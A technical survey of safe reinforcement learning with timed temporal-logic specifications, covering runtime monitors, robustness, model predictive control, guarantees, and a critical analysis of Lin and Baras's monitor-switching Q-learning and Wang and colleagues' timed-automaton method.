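# Safe reinforcement learning under timed temporal-logic specifications: monitoring, correction and guarantees

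## Timed specifications, monitors and the kinds of guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a robot or a program) learns by trial and error. It receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must respect whatever the reward, for example that a drone keeps clear of buildings. Both the task and these requirements can be written as a formula in a timed temporal logic, a formal language for stating what happens and when. One such formula, put into English, is "visit A within 10 steps and never touch an obstacle". The formula is called a specification because it specifies which behaviours count as correct.

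A specification of this kind can also be used to monitor the agent while it runs. A trace is the record of what has held at each step of a run. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the formula has already been satisfied for good, has already been violated, or is still undecided. An agent that receives a bad report may be able to change its plan in time. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in such formulas to two weaknesses of plain reward. A learner can collect reward in ways its designers never wanted, and a reward function is a clumsy way to describe a task that stretches over time.

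### Why the current position is not enough

The agent's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a finite set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a labelling function that gives the basic facts ("at A", "at an obstacle") true in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

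Q-learning looks for the best policy without any knowledge of the probabilities T. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action, of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, one entry changes:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Planning, Monitoring and Learning with Safety and Temporal Constraints for Robotic Systems* (2019), states that convergence requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, with suitably chosen step sizes. The thesis also notes that the table stops changing when training stops, so the policy may be wrong if the world later changes.

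Suppose a corridor has five cells, with A in cell 1, B in cell 5 and the agent in cell 3. The task is "visit B before A, within 10 steps", and in each step the agent moves one cell or waits. The agent can finish in six steps by moving two cells right and then four left, but no policy that always picks the same action in a given cell can do this. If the policy picks "left" in cell 3, the agent never reaches B. If it picks "right", the agent can reach B but turns round whenever it returns to cell 3. A policy that chooses at random in cell 3 will succeed sometimes. The reward R(s, a, s′) has the same defect, because its value for a step into cell 1 doesn't depend on whether the agent has visited B or whether the step falls within the 10-step limit.

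Adding the missing history to the state fixes this. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves from one to another as it reads the labels of the trace. Four states are enough here: B still to come, B visited, task done and task failed. A clock that counts steps from 0 to 10 tracks the deadline. The agent then learns on triples of cell, automaton state and clock value. The process is Markov again because the next triple depends only on the current triple and the action. In cell 3, the agent can now go right if it has yet to visit B and left if it has already done so, and the reward can be attached to entering "done" or "failed". The clock is needed because an agent in cell 3 that has visited B can still arrive in time if the clock is at 8, but not if it is at 9.

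Lin learns on extended states of this sort, as do Wang and colleagues, but Lin uses a separate table for each way of doing the task. Extending the state enlarges the corridor's table from 5 rows to 5 × 4 × 11 = 220, though the agent can never reach many of the extended states. A second clock with the same range would multiply the number of rows by 11 again.

### Operators with time bounds

The automaton has to come from somewhere, and in this field it comes from a formula. Formulas combine basic facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), plus operators about time. In the step-counting version that Wang and colleagues use, a formula is true or false at a step i of the trace, and a window [a, b] limits how far ahead of i the operator reaches:

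- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some step from i + a to i + b.
- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every step from i + a to i + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some step j from i + a to i + b, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

"Until" (U) is the basic operator. F[a,b] φ abbreviates "true U[a,b] φ", and G[a,b] φ abbreviates ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, since φ holds throughout the window exactly when ¬φ never holds in it. An operator written without a window applies to all future times. The corridor task becomes (¬A U B) ∧ F[0,10] A.

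Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ in ways that can change the verdict. Lin's definition requires φ to hold even at the step where ψ holds, so "¬B until B" can never be true. The encoding in a later chapter of the same thesis requires φ only up to the step before. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), differs more from both, because it requires the first occurrence of ψ to fall inside the time window. If a robot visits d at steps 3 and 10, F[8,15] d is true under the common reading because of the visit at step 10, but false under Bollig's because the first visit came too early. Bollig chose this convention because it makes the automata simpler to build. Anyone who compares two methods on the same formula should check which definition each one uses.

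These languages descend from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs and whose operators have no windows. Ron Koymans added windows in 1990 with metric temporal logic (MTL). When time is continuous, MTL formulas such as "every p is followed by q exactly 5 time units later" require infinite precision, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of requirements containing such formulas is satisfiable. In 1996 Alur, Feder and Henzinger, in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, proposed metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which forbids windows that consist of a single instant. It still allows formulas to require q between 4.9 and 5.1 time units after p, or with any finer precision short of exactness. They proved that satisfiability is decidable for MITL, and that the problem is complete for exponential space but drops to polynomial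 space if every window starts at zero or never ends.

The ban serves little purpose on a trace of discrete steps. There, F[0,2] p means that p holds now, at the next step or at the one after, which plain LTL can already express. Wang and colleagues accordingly allow windows with equal ends and still call the logic MITL. MTL and MITL are therefore nearly equivalent for an agent that counts steps, and the choice of name depends more on an author's background than on the task.

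Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published in 2004, keeps the time-bounded operators but replaces labels such as "at A" with comparisons between a measured quantity and a threshold, such as "speed below 2" or "distance to the wall at least 1". Each comparison also provides a margin, which is how far the quantity is from the threshold.

### Robustness

A true formula may be true by a hair. Robustness measures by how much, and the rules, as Lin sets them out, follow the shape of the formula:

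- For a comparison f < d, robustness is d minus the current value of f.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the minimum of the parts; for "or", the maximum.
- For "always", take the minimum over the window; for "eventually", the maximum.

Lin lists no rule for "until". For each step j in the window, the usual rule takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at j and φ's lowest robustness before j. The robustness of "φ until ψ" is the largest of these values.

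For example, a vehicle on a straight track must be past the 4-metre mark at some step from 2 to 4 and short of 7 metres at every step from 0 to 4. If x is its position in metres, the specification is F[2,4] (x > 4) ∧ G[0,4] (x < 7). The trace has five steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Margin for x > 4, that is x − 4 | outside window | outside window | −1 | 1 | 0 |
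| Margin for x < 7, that is 7 − x | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The "eventually" part has robustness max(−1, 1, 0) = 1, and the "always" part has robustness min(7, 5, 4, 2, 3) = 2. The conjunction takes the smaller value, 1, so the formula is true and stays true if every position is off by less than a metre. A negative value would have meant a violation of that size. When the robustness is exactly zero, the formula may be true or false. At step 4, for example, x = 4 gives a margin of 0, and "x > 4" is false.

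The robustness value does not measure how much delay the plan can tolerate. If the vehicle in the same trace waited one step at the start, its positions would be 0, 0, 2, 3, 5 and the robustness would still be 1. If it waited two steps, the positions would be 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and the robustness would drop to −1, so the plan can absorb only one step of delay. For this reason Lin distinguishes space robustness, the quantity computed above, from time robustness, which is how far the trace can shift earlier or later before the formula changes its truth value. Time robustness can matter more when deadlines are tight.

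### Verdicts on a run that is still going on

Robustness, so computed, needs a trace that covers all the windows. A monitor has only the part that has happened. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave what is now the standard answer, a semantics with three values. Take the finite trace so far and consider every way in which it could continue for ever:

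- If every continuation makes the formula true, the verdict is satisfied.
- If no continuation does, the verdict is violated.
- Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

Bauer and colleagues argue that two truth values would mislead. Take the requirement that nothing bad happens before a program calls its initialisation routine. Before the call, if nothing bad has happened, neither "true" nor "false" is justified, because later events could still satisfy or violate the requirement. Once the call is made with nothing bad before it, the formula is true whatever follows. By definition, the verdict becomes final at the first step after which no future event can alter it. Bollig proves that it then never changes. Bauer and colleagues also show how to build such a monitor automatically from an LTL formula, as a deterministic finite-state machine of the smallest possible size.

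In Lin's manipulation example, a robot arm that has begun to close its gripper must not move until the force sensor reads more than 1 newton, written G(grasp → (v = 0) U (force > 1)). Lin simulated one correct run and four faulty ones, using a monitor for this formula and a second monitor that compared each run with the planned sequence of actions. The plan monitor detected three of the faults (commands at wrong positions, a move to a wrong position), and the formula monitor detected the fourth, in which the arm moved before the grasp was complete.

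Some formulas never receive a verdict under this scheme. One example is G(a → F b), which requires every visit to a to be eventually followed by b. After any finite trace, b could hold at every later step, making the formula true, or a could occur once more with no b ever again, making it false. In Bollig's terms, every finite trace is therefore an "ugly" prefix, one that no continuation can turn into a good or a bad one. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites a count in which 43 of 97 formulas, drawn from a collection of patterns that software engineers use, never receive a verdict on any trace. It addresses this by assuming that the system behaves like a Markov chain, a process that moves at random with fixed probabilities, and issuing a "true" or "false" with a degree of confidence.

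A simpler remedy is to add a deadline, changing the requirement to G(a → F[0,5] b). If the robot visits a at step 12 and b does not occur at any step from 12 to 17, the monitor reports a violation at step 17, because no later b can meet the deadline. The formula is now a safety property, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. The monitor can still never report "satisfied", since a later a may not be followed by b in time. To make that verdict possible, the outer operator needs a bound as well. With G[0,100], the last a that counts is at step 100 and its deadline is step 105, so the monitor must give a final verdict by then. In general, if every temporal operator in a formula has a finite window, a trace of a known length is enough to decide whether the formula holds. This is a practical reason to include deadlines in a robot's task even when the task is not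 urgent.

The number of clocks a monitor needs for such a formula depends on the window. One clock is enough for "b within 5 steps". It starts at the oldest unanswered a, because a single b answers every pending a. One clock is not enough for "b between 3 and 5 steps later", because a b at step 15 answers visits to a at steps 10 to 12 but not one at step 13. Bollig identifies these simultaneous obligations as the reason future operators are harder to monitor than past operators.

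Two limits apply to every monitor of this kind. First, it uses only the formula and the trace, with no model of the robot. If the agent in the corridor reaches B only at step 8, it needs four more steps to reach A and cannot meet the deadline of 10. The verdict at step 8 is still undecided, because the formula does not rule out A being true at the next step. The monitor reports the violation only at step 10. Judging earlier whether the deadline can still be met is a separate problem, which requires knowing how fast the agent can move. Second, a correct monitor guarantees that its reports are correct, but not that the agent will satisfy the specification. Bauer and colleagues state explicitly that runtime verification detects violations but does not change the system's behaviour. Self-correction, in which the agent changes its plan, action or objective in response to the monitor, is an additional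 mechanism, and any guarantee about it needs a separate argument.

### Planning again at every step

A common mechanism for correction is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller uses the current state x(k) and a model of the system, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), to compute the inputs u for the next T steps that minimise a cost, such as the distance from a reference path, while respecting limits on inputs and states. It applies only the first of these inputs, then measures the new state and solves the problem again, so each new plan accounts for deviations from the previous one.

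The weakness is that the next calculation may have no solution. Suppose a car is 4 metres along a track, moving at 3 metres per step towards a wall at 10 metres. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, then moves at the new speed. A controller that looks one step ahead may accelerate to 4, since that puts the car at 8 metres, still short of the wall. At the next step, even full braking only reduces the speed to 3, which would put the car at 11 metres, past the wall, so the controller has no safe option left.

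A controller has recursive feasibility if this cannot happen, so that a solution now implies a solution at every later step. The standard way to obtain it is to require every plan to end in a state from which some known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, suppose the controller plans three steps ahead and every plan must end with the car at rest. This rules out accelerating from the start but still allows braking, which takes the car to 6, 7 and 7 metres. One step later, the unused part of the old plan followed by one step of the known controller is always a valid plan. This argument relies on the model being exact. If wind or wheel slip can push the system off the prediction, the plan needs margins wide enough to absorb the push, and the proof needs a bound on its strength.

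Deadlines make recursive feasibility harder. A robot that stands still will never hit the wall, but it will miss "visit A by step 10". For a timed task, each plan must end in a state that leaves enough time to satisfy the rest of the formula, and the set of such states shrinks with every step.

### What a guarantee covers

Methods that "guarantee" a specification can make claims of very different strengths. The strongest claim is that every run satisfies the formula. Manganaris and colleagues describe the classical way to establish this, model checking, which explores all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirms the formula or returns a run that violates it. A proof of recursive feasibility can give an equally strong guarantee for a controller. Both guarantees cover only runs of the model. This limitation is Lin's reason for monitoring, since what engineers verify at design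 time may not hold for the machine in a real environment.

A weaker claim gives a minimum probability of satisfaction, for instance that a run satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.99. This is often the most that anyone can prove when the environment is random. The probability may describe each run or the data behind the guarantee. If each run independently succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of no violation in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If 0.99 is instead the confidence that the data were representative, then with that probability the guarantee holds for every run; otherwise there is no guarantee for any run.

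Guarantees of the third kind hold once training has converged. The Q-learning theorem is one of these. It applies in the limit of infinitely many visits, so it does not limit violations during training or establish when the table is good enough. The best policy for the reward may also differ from the best policy for the formula. Suppose one route completes a task in 2 steps with probability 0.8 and another in 10 steps with probability 0.9, both within the deadline, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on completion. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the first route is worth 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 and the second 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31. A converged learner will therefore take the first route, even though it fails twice as often. To claim that convergence yields satisfaction, a paper must show that the reward ranks policies in the same order as the formula.

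The last group of methods has no proof, only reports that the formula held in the runs tried. This evidence is useful, especially if the tests were designed to find failures. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification, a search for inputs that break the specification, and note that it finds bugs without certifying their absence. The number of runs also limits the conclusion. A hundred independent runs without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent, and that bound applies only under the test conditions. In Lin's tests, the two monitors detected all four faults, which shows only that they work on those faults.

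The phrase "finite-time" has different meanings in three research areas. In work on timed tasks, a finite-time guarantee is a proof that the agent completes the task by the deadline in the formula. In control theory, the phrase describes a system that reaches its target exactly after a finite time, rather than only getting closer to it. Under the law dx/dt = −x, for example, the error shrinks forever without reaching zero, whereas under dx/dt = −√x an error of 4 reaches zero after 4 time units. In learning theory, a finite-time result bounds the number of training samples after which a policy is, with high probability, within a stated distance of the best one. A controller's settling time can help to prove that a deadline is met, provided that it is shorter than the time available and that the limits on speed and force permit it. A bound on samples cannot do so by itself, because it concerns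 the amount of training, and a well-trained agent may still miss the deadline.

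## Q-learning with one monitor for each way of doing the task

A robot can often complete a task in more than one way. If it has learned only one and an obstacle later blocks that route, its fixed Q-table no longer helps. In *Metric Interval Temporal Logic based Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Monitoring and Self-Correction*, Lin and Baras (2020) propose training a separate Q-table for each way. At run time, the robot follows one table while monitors track all the ways, and it switches tables when the current one leads to a violation.

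Lin's thesis sets out the method in detail and tries it on a grid with five marked locations, a to e. The robot must never touch an obstacle, and it can choose where to deliver its information:

- To report at d, it collects information at e without having visited d before, then returns to d between 8 and 15 steps after the visit to e.
- To report at a, it collects information at b without having visited a before, goes on to c between 5 and 10 steps later without visiting any other marked location on the way, and eventually returns to a.

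### From one formula to several monitors

The construction first deletes the time windows, so that F[8,15] d becomes F d. This is because Lin builds the automaton with Bauer's *LTL3 Tools* (2008–2018), whose input language has no windows. The tools turn a formula into a three-valued monitor with states coloured green for satisfied, red for violated and yellow for undecided. Bauer and colleagues also show how to build such monitors directly for a timed logic, but that construction is much more complicated.

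Lin's small example is (¬d U e) ∧ F d, which means "don't visit d before e, and visit d eventually". Its monitor has four states.

| State | Colour | If the robot visits e | If the robot visits d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | moves to "e visited" | moves to "failed" |
| e visited | yellow | stays | moves to "done" |
| Done | green | stays | stays |
| Failed | red | stays | stays |

In the worst case, the number of monitor states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But Bauer and colleagues found that, for the 54 formulas in their collection that a monitor can usefully check, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

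The next step is to list the simple paths from the start to a green state. A path is simple if it uses no transition twice. The small example has one such path, e then d. For the grid task, Lin lists four paths of interest.

| Path | Where the robot reports | Visit with a time window |
|---|---|---|
| e, d | d | d, 8 to 15 steps after e |
| b, e, d | d | d, 8 to 15 steps after e |
| b, c, a | a | c, 5 to 10 steps after b |
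| b, c, e, d | d | d, 8 to 15 steps after e |

Each path becomes a sub-task monitor. At every stage it accepts exactly one location, and a visit to any other marked location turns it red. The monitor for e, d therefore turns red as soon as the robot visits b, although the task allows a robot that will report at d to pass through b. This strictness is why the path b, c, e, d is included. A robot just starting the task has no reason to take it, but one that set out to report at a and has already visited b and c needs it, because no other path ending at d matches its visits so far.

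The last step puts the time windows back. Lin requires the formula to have the form (φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₘ) ∧ φₛ, where the φᵢ are the alternatives and φₛ is what they share, such as avoiding obstacles. One alternative together with φₛ is a root task. Each sub-task monitor's path completes a root task, and the monitor receives only that task's windows. The visit to c therefore has a window on the path b, c, a but none on b, c, e, d. A transition with a window can be taken only while the clock is within that window. The clock is off at the start and begins to count when the monitor enters a particular state, which it reaches after b on the path b, c, a and after e on the paths that end in d. The definition states which transition receives the window but not which event starts the clock. Lin's diagrams show the starting event. Later work on drone missions adopted monitors of this kind.

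To match paths with root tasks, Lin assumes that no run can complete two root tasks, arguing that there would otherwise be little point in stating separate objectives. The grid task breaks this assumption, since a robot that visits b, c, e, d and a in that order, at suitable intervals, has reported at both places. This causes no problem here because a run ends at the first green state and only one objective ends at each of d and a. The matching would be ambiguous, however, if one alternative were "e, then d within 10 steps" and the other "b, then d within 20", because the path b, e, d would complete either of them and nothing would determine which time window to attach.

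Lin states two further restrictions on the method. Each location can carry at most one clock bound, and windows cannot be nested, which excludes F[10,20] G[0,5] p ("between 10 and 20 steps from now, reach the charger and stay there for 5 more steps"). Windows on "always" are also a difficulty. The definition permits them, but deleting the window from G[3,5] p leaves G p, whose monitor can never turn green because p may always fail later. With no green state, there are no paths to list.

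Strictly, "never touch an obstacle" causes the same problem. A monitor for a formula that includes G ¬obs has no green state, yet Lin uses this clause in the formula for the grid automaton and then lists paths that end in green. The natural fix is to require the robot to avoid obstacles only until it finishes. The simulation presumably does this in effect, since the run stops when the robot finishes.

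### One table for each path

For each path, the robot learns a Q-table over triples of cell, monitor state and clock value. The grid has 20 by 20 cells, and the robot has eight actions because it can move left, right, up or down by one or two cells per step. On the path b, c, a, the clock runs only between b and c and takes the values 0 to 10. Counting cells with obstacles, this gives 400 × (1 + 11 + 1) = 5,200 triples and, with eight actions each, 41,600 table entries. The four tables together cover 26,800 triples, which is small by machine learning standards.

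The reward measures progress along the path. Lin defines a monitor state's distance as the number of transitions between it and green, with red states infinitely far away. A step that reduces the distance earns a positive reward, a step into a red state earns a negative one, and all other steps earn zero. On the path b, c, a, the robot earns a positive reward at b, another at c if it arrives inside the window, and a third at a. Without these intermediate rewards, the robot would wander for a long time before it first completed the whole sequence by chance. In each training episode, the robot starts from a random cell and continues until the monitor is green. It mostly takes the action with the highest current estimate, but sometimes takes another one to explore.

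Training would normally involve many collisions. Lin excludes them with an assumption called safe exploration, under which the robot can recognise every location it could reach with a single action. If the learning algorithm proposes an action that leads to a red state, the robot receives the penalty and stays where it is. The algorithm still records in the table that the action is bad.

This works for walls because, in Lin's robot model, an action taken in a given cell always leads to the same next cell. If the robot's wheels could slip, recognising the neighbouring cells would not be enough. The trace records only the robot's position at each step, so if a two-cell move jumped over a single obstacle cell, the crossing would not be recorded. Lin does not say whether the simulation blocks such moves.

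One-step knowledge of its surroundings does not protect the robot from missing a deadline. Suppose it is on its way from b to c, the clock is at 10 and c is three cells away. Every action now leads to a missed window and so to a red state, and the robot refuses them all. In Lin's description, the clock advances after an action and an episode ends only when the monitor turns green. Taken literally, this means the robot would stand still for ever with the clock at 10. A programmer can easily add a reset to a simulation. A real robot can avoid a wall by refusing to drive into it, but refusing to act does not stop time from passing. To meet the deadline, it would have to recognise the danger several steps earlier, while c was still within reach.

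Lin does not prove that a robot with converged tables will satisfy the specification, and in general the progress reward can favour a failing policy over a successful one. Suppose that b marks two cells. The near one is 2 steps from the start, but c is 12 steps beyond it, which is too far for the window. The other is 15 steps from the start, with c 6 steps further on and a another 5. Let progress earn 1, let a missed window cost 1 and end the episode, and let the discount be 0.9 per step:

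- Near cell: 0.9² − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, and the task fails.
- Far cell: 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9²¹ + 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.21 + 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.38, and the task succeeds.

A converged learner goes to the near cell and fails. A larger penalty would reverse this preference, but Lin gives no values for the rewards or the discount. The conflict disappears if every letter marks a single cell. The robot then always leaves b from the same place with the clock at zero, however it got there, so earning the reward at b early does no harm later. A proof looks quite feasible for that case if moves are deterministic.

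A separate table for every path also repeats work. The robot learns the leg from e to d three times, once for each path that contains it. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) instead uses one set of neural networks for each automaton state, and the agent changes networks whenever the automaton changes state. The difference matters for larger tasks. If a robot must visit five places in any order, the automaton needs 2⁵ = 32 states to record which places the robot has visited, but there are 5! = 120 paths through them. A single table over the whole automaton, of the kind that Wang and colleagues later used for timed tasks, also avoids the repetition. However, the separate tables provide a ready-made list of complete plans, which the switching rule depends on.

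### Changing monitors during a run

Before a run, someone must choose which path the robot should try first. Lin suggests either the path with the shortest distance on the grid or the one whose table predicts the highest total reward; the latter normally has fewer obstacles around it. The robot then follows the table for the chosen path. The other monitors read the same trace, and each is turned off when it becomes red.

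Under the switching rule, when the current table selects an action that would lead to a red state, the robot does not carry it out. It turns off the current monitor, looks for another that the trace so far has not violated, and continues with that monitor's table. Lin presents this rule as a proposition, but it is a definition of what the robot does and includes no claim that the task will then succeed.

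Lin reports two simulated runs, both starting with the path b, c, a. In one, the robot visits b, c and a in order on the same grid as in training. Between b and c it moves two cells at a time wherever it can, because at a slower pace it could not reach c within 10 steps. From c to a it picks its speed at random, which Lin says is because that leg has no deadline.

The explanation doesn't quite work, because with any discount below 1 the reward at a is worth more the sooner it arrives, so a converged table would also send the robot there at full speed. Either the discount was 1 or training stopped before the table had converged. Lin does not report the number of training episodes.

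In the other run a rectangular obstacle, absent during training, makes a unreachable. The definitions determine what happens to each monitor:

| Event | e, d | b, e, d | b, c, a | b, c, e, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits b | turns red | continues | continues | continues |
| Robot visits c | off | turns red | continues | continues |
| Next move towards a would hit the obstacle | off | off | turned off | takes over |

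The robot has already completed b and c in the sequence b, c, e, d, so it goes on to e and then to d. It travels the last leg below full speed because it must not arrive before 8 steps have passed. The robot corrects itself by dropping an objective it can no longer reach, keeping the progress it has made, and completing the task in another way without new training.

The rule does not support Lin's general conclusion from these runs that the robot can correct itself and accomplish the task if that is still possible. When the robot abandons a, it knows only that the next cell on its learned route is blocked. A single new obstacle in that cell would trigger the same switch even if the robot could get round it with one sidestep. The tables for the other paths come from the same training on the old grid, so a new obstacle may well lie on their routes too. After two such encounters, the robot could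 run out of monitors and give up on a task it could have completed with a short detour.

The rule also ignores the time remaining, since the monitors contain no model of how fast the robot can move. For example, a task might require the robot to reach d within 15 steps of the start. At step 13 its current plan fails, and another path that ends in d is still undecided. If d is nine cells away, the robot needs five steps even at full speed and cannot arrive before step 18. The rule still switches to this path, and the violation comes at step 16. The simulated run does not test this weakness, because its only remaining window opens after the visit to e. That visit comes after the switch, so the robot loses no time by having first tried to reach a.

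The learned tables could have provided a remedy. The clock value is part of the learning state, so each table already estimates the reward that the robot can still collect from its present cell and clock value. Lin suggests choosing the first path by total reward but does not use total reward when the robot switches. These estimates could also decide which monitor takes over if several survive. If a delay between b and c leaves the robot unable to reach c in time, the monitors for b, e, d and b, c, e, d are both still undecided. The first sends the robot straight to e and the second sends it through c for no purpose, but the rule does not rank them.

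*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) leaves this kind of choice to the learner. Its task monitor allows more than one next sub-task, and the learned policy selects among them at each step, so its choice can reflect what the agent learned about its current state. However, that policy also comes from training and has no special provision for an obstacle that appears afterwards. Lin and Baras's fixed rule is cruder, but it works without anticipating obstacles because it reacts to whatever blocks the next move.

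The evidence for the method is thin because it comes from only one map, one task and two simulated scenarios. It includes no success rates over many maps or obstacle positions, and no comparison with obvious alternatives such as a single table or brief retraining after the obstacle appears. The grid also ignores momentum and exact position, which Lin and Baras handle with a trajectory planner in *Optimization-based Motion Planning and Runtime Monitoring for Robotic Agent*.

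### The printed formula and the intended task

Lin describes the grid task in English and also gives it as a formula. With G ¬obs added for the obstacles, the formula is

((¬d U e) → F[8,15] d) ∨ (¬a U (b → F[5,10] c) ∧ F a)

An earlier page of the same chapter gives the windows as [5,10] for d and [10,20] for c, but the case study uses the ones above. With the brackets as written, the obstacle clause would by the usual conventions apply only to the alternative that ends at a, but the definition of a root task makes clear that it should cover both.

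The larger problem is that the formula does not express the task. Under the standard semantics, "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", and ¬d U e is true only if the robot visits e. If the robot never visits e, ¬d U e is false, so the implication is true and the whole alternative counts as satisfied. The same happens if the robot visits d first, which the English description forbids.

The window is also wrong. The steps in F[8,15] d count from the beginning of the run, not from the visit to e, because no enclosing operator shifts its starting point.

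The alternative that ends at a fails for a similar reason. The statement b → F[5,10] c is true whenever the robot is not at b, so if the robot starts elsewhere, the "until" is fulfilled at step 0. Only F a remains, so the robot may go straight to a without collecting anything.

The following runs show the effect. In each, the robot starts away from all five locations, avoids obstacles and visits only the locations named.

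| Run | Task as described in English | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the start for ever | not done | true |
| Visits d at step 3 and e at step 5 | wrong order | true |
| Visits e at step 7 and d at step 9 | d too early | true |
| Goes straight to a | nothing collected | true |
| Visits e at step 12 and d at step 24 | done | false |

Obstacles aside, the formula is false only if the robot visits e before d, does not visit d from step 8 to step 15, and never visits a. The self-corrected run seems to meet all three conditions. If single-cell moves cannot take the robot from b to c within 10 steps, the two are at least 11 cells apart, and the trip takes at least 6 steps at full speed. The robot also needs at least 1 step to reach b, 1 from c to e and 8 from e to d, so it reaches d no earlier than step 16. It never visits a. Provided that the robot starts on none of the five locations,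 the run that Lin presents as a successful correction satisfies the English description but violates the printed formula.

Errors of this kind are common. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) used four rounds of surveys and interviews to study how students and researchers understand LTL. Participants made more errors when translating English into formulas than when explaining formulas in English or judging whether a trace satisfies a formula. The 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, made errors similar to the students'. The project began after two of its members heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

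For reporting at d, a formula that fits the description is

¬d U (e ∧ F[8,15] d)

Because F[8,15] d now stands next to e inside the "until", its window opens at the visit to e. The robot can no longer satisfy the formula by avoiding e, and d must not come first. For reporting at a, the corresponding formula is

¬a U (b ∧ (¬(a ∨ d ∨ e) U[5,10] (c ∧ F a)))

which requires the robot to visit b before a, to reach c between 5 and 10 steps later with no visit to a, d or e in between, and to visit a after that.

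These repairs match the sub-task monitors in Lin's diagrams, whose clocks start at e and at b. The monitors therefore express the intended task, and the error is in the formula they were supposedly built from. Giving the printed formula to another tool would produce a monitor for a different and much easier task.

The English leaves open whether a later visit to e can count, and under the repaired formula for d it can. For example, the formula is true if the robot visits e at step 3, misses the window, returns to e at step 20 and reaches d for the first time at step 30, because the "until" may refer to the later visit. To make the first visit binding, a designer can replace ¬d with ¬d ∧ ¬e on the left of the "until".

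## Learning timed tasks from automata, reward machines and subgoals

Lin and Baras divide a task into paths and learn a separate Q-table for each. Wang and colleagues instead represent the entire formula with one timed automaton. They train a single learner on this automaton, which determines when the learner earns a reward. Their method also applies to robots that sometimes slip and whose sensors don't reveal exactly where they are.

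### From a formula to a timed automaton

The automaton is a timed limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. A generalised one has several sets of accepting states, and the run must visit each set infinitely often. "Limit-deterministic" means that the automaton may make a nondeterministic jump to another state early on, without reading a label, but after the jump every label leads to exactly one next state. The learner treats the jump as an extra action. "Timed" means that transitions can carry time windows, as in Lin's monitors.

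A task with deadlines needs little of this. In the first experiment, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid must visit a between steps 5 and 10 and b between steps 15 and 20, and a visit before the window opens counts as a failure. A formula for this task is

(¬a U[5,10] a) ∧ (¬b U[15,20] b)

The left half is true exactly when the first visit to a falls between steps 5 and 10. Four states and one clock that counts steps from the start are enough.

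| State | Robot visits | Clock | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a | a | 5 to 10 | Waiting for b |
| Waiting for a | a | below 5 | Failed |
| Waiting for a | b | any | Failed |
| Waiting for a | neither | 10 | Failed |
| Waiting for b | b | 15 to 20 | Done |
| Waiting for b | b | below 15 | Failed |
| Waiting for b | anything else | 20 | Failed |

In all other cases the automaton stays in its current state.

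The learner's extended state consists of the cell, the automaton state and the clock value. The robot can be waiting for *a* only at clock values 0 to 9, because the automaton leaves that state at step 10 whatever happens. It can be waiting for *b* at values 5 to 19. That makes 10 + 15 = 25 combinations of automaton state and clock value, or 625 extended states on 25 cells, plus "done" and "failed", which end the episode. Without the windows, "*a*, then *b*" would need only 2 × 25 = 50. With five actions, the Q-table grows from 250 entries to 3,125. Splitting every time step into ten would change the windows to [50,100] and [150,200] and raise the number of extended states to 6,250, although the task is the same.

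One clock is enough here because both windows count from the start of the run. If the robot also had to visit b 5 to 10 steps after a, it would need to remember which of six possible steps it visited a on, and each "waiting for b" state would split into as many as six. For this reason, Wang and colleagues list their single global clock as a limitation. Their formal definition of the combined process leaves the clock out of the state, though the accompanying text includes it.

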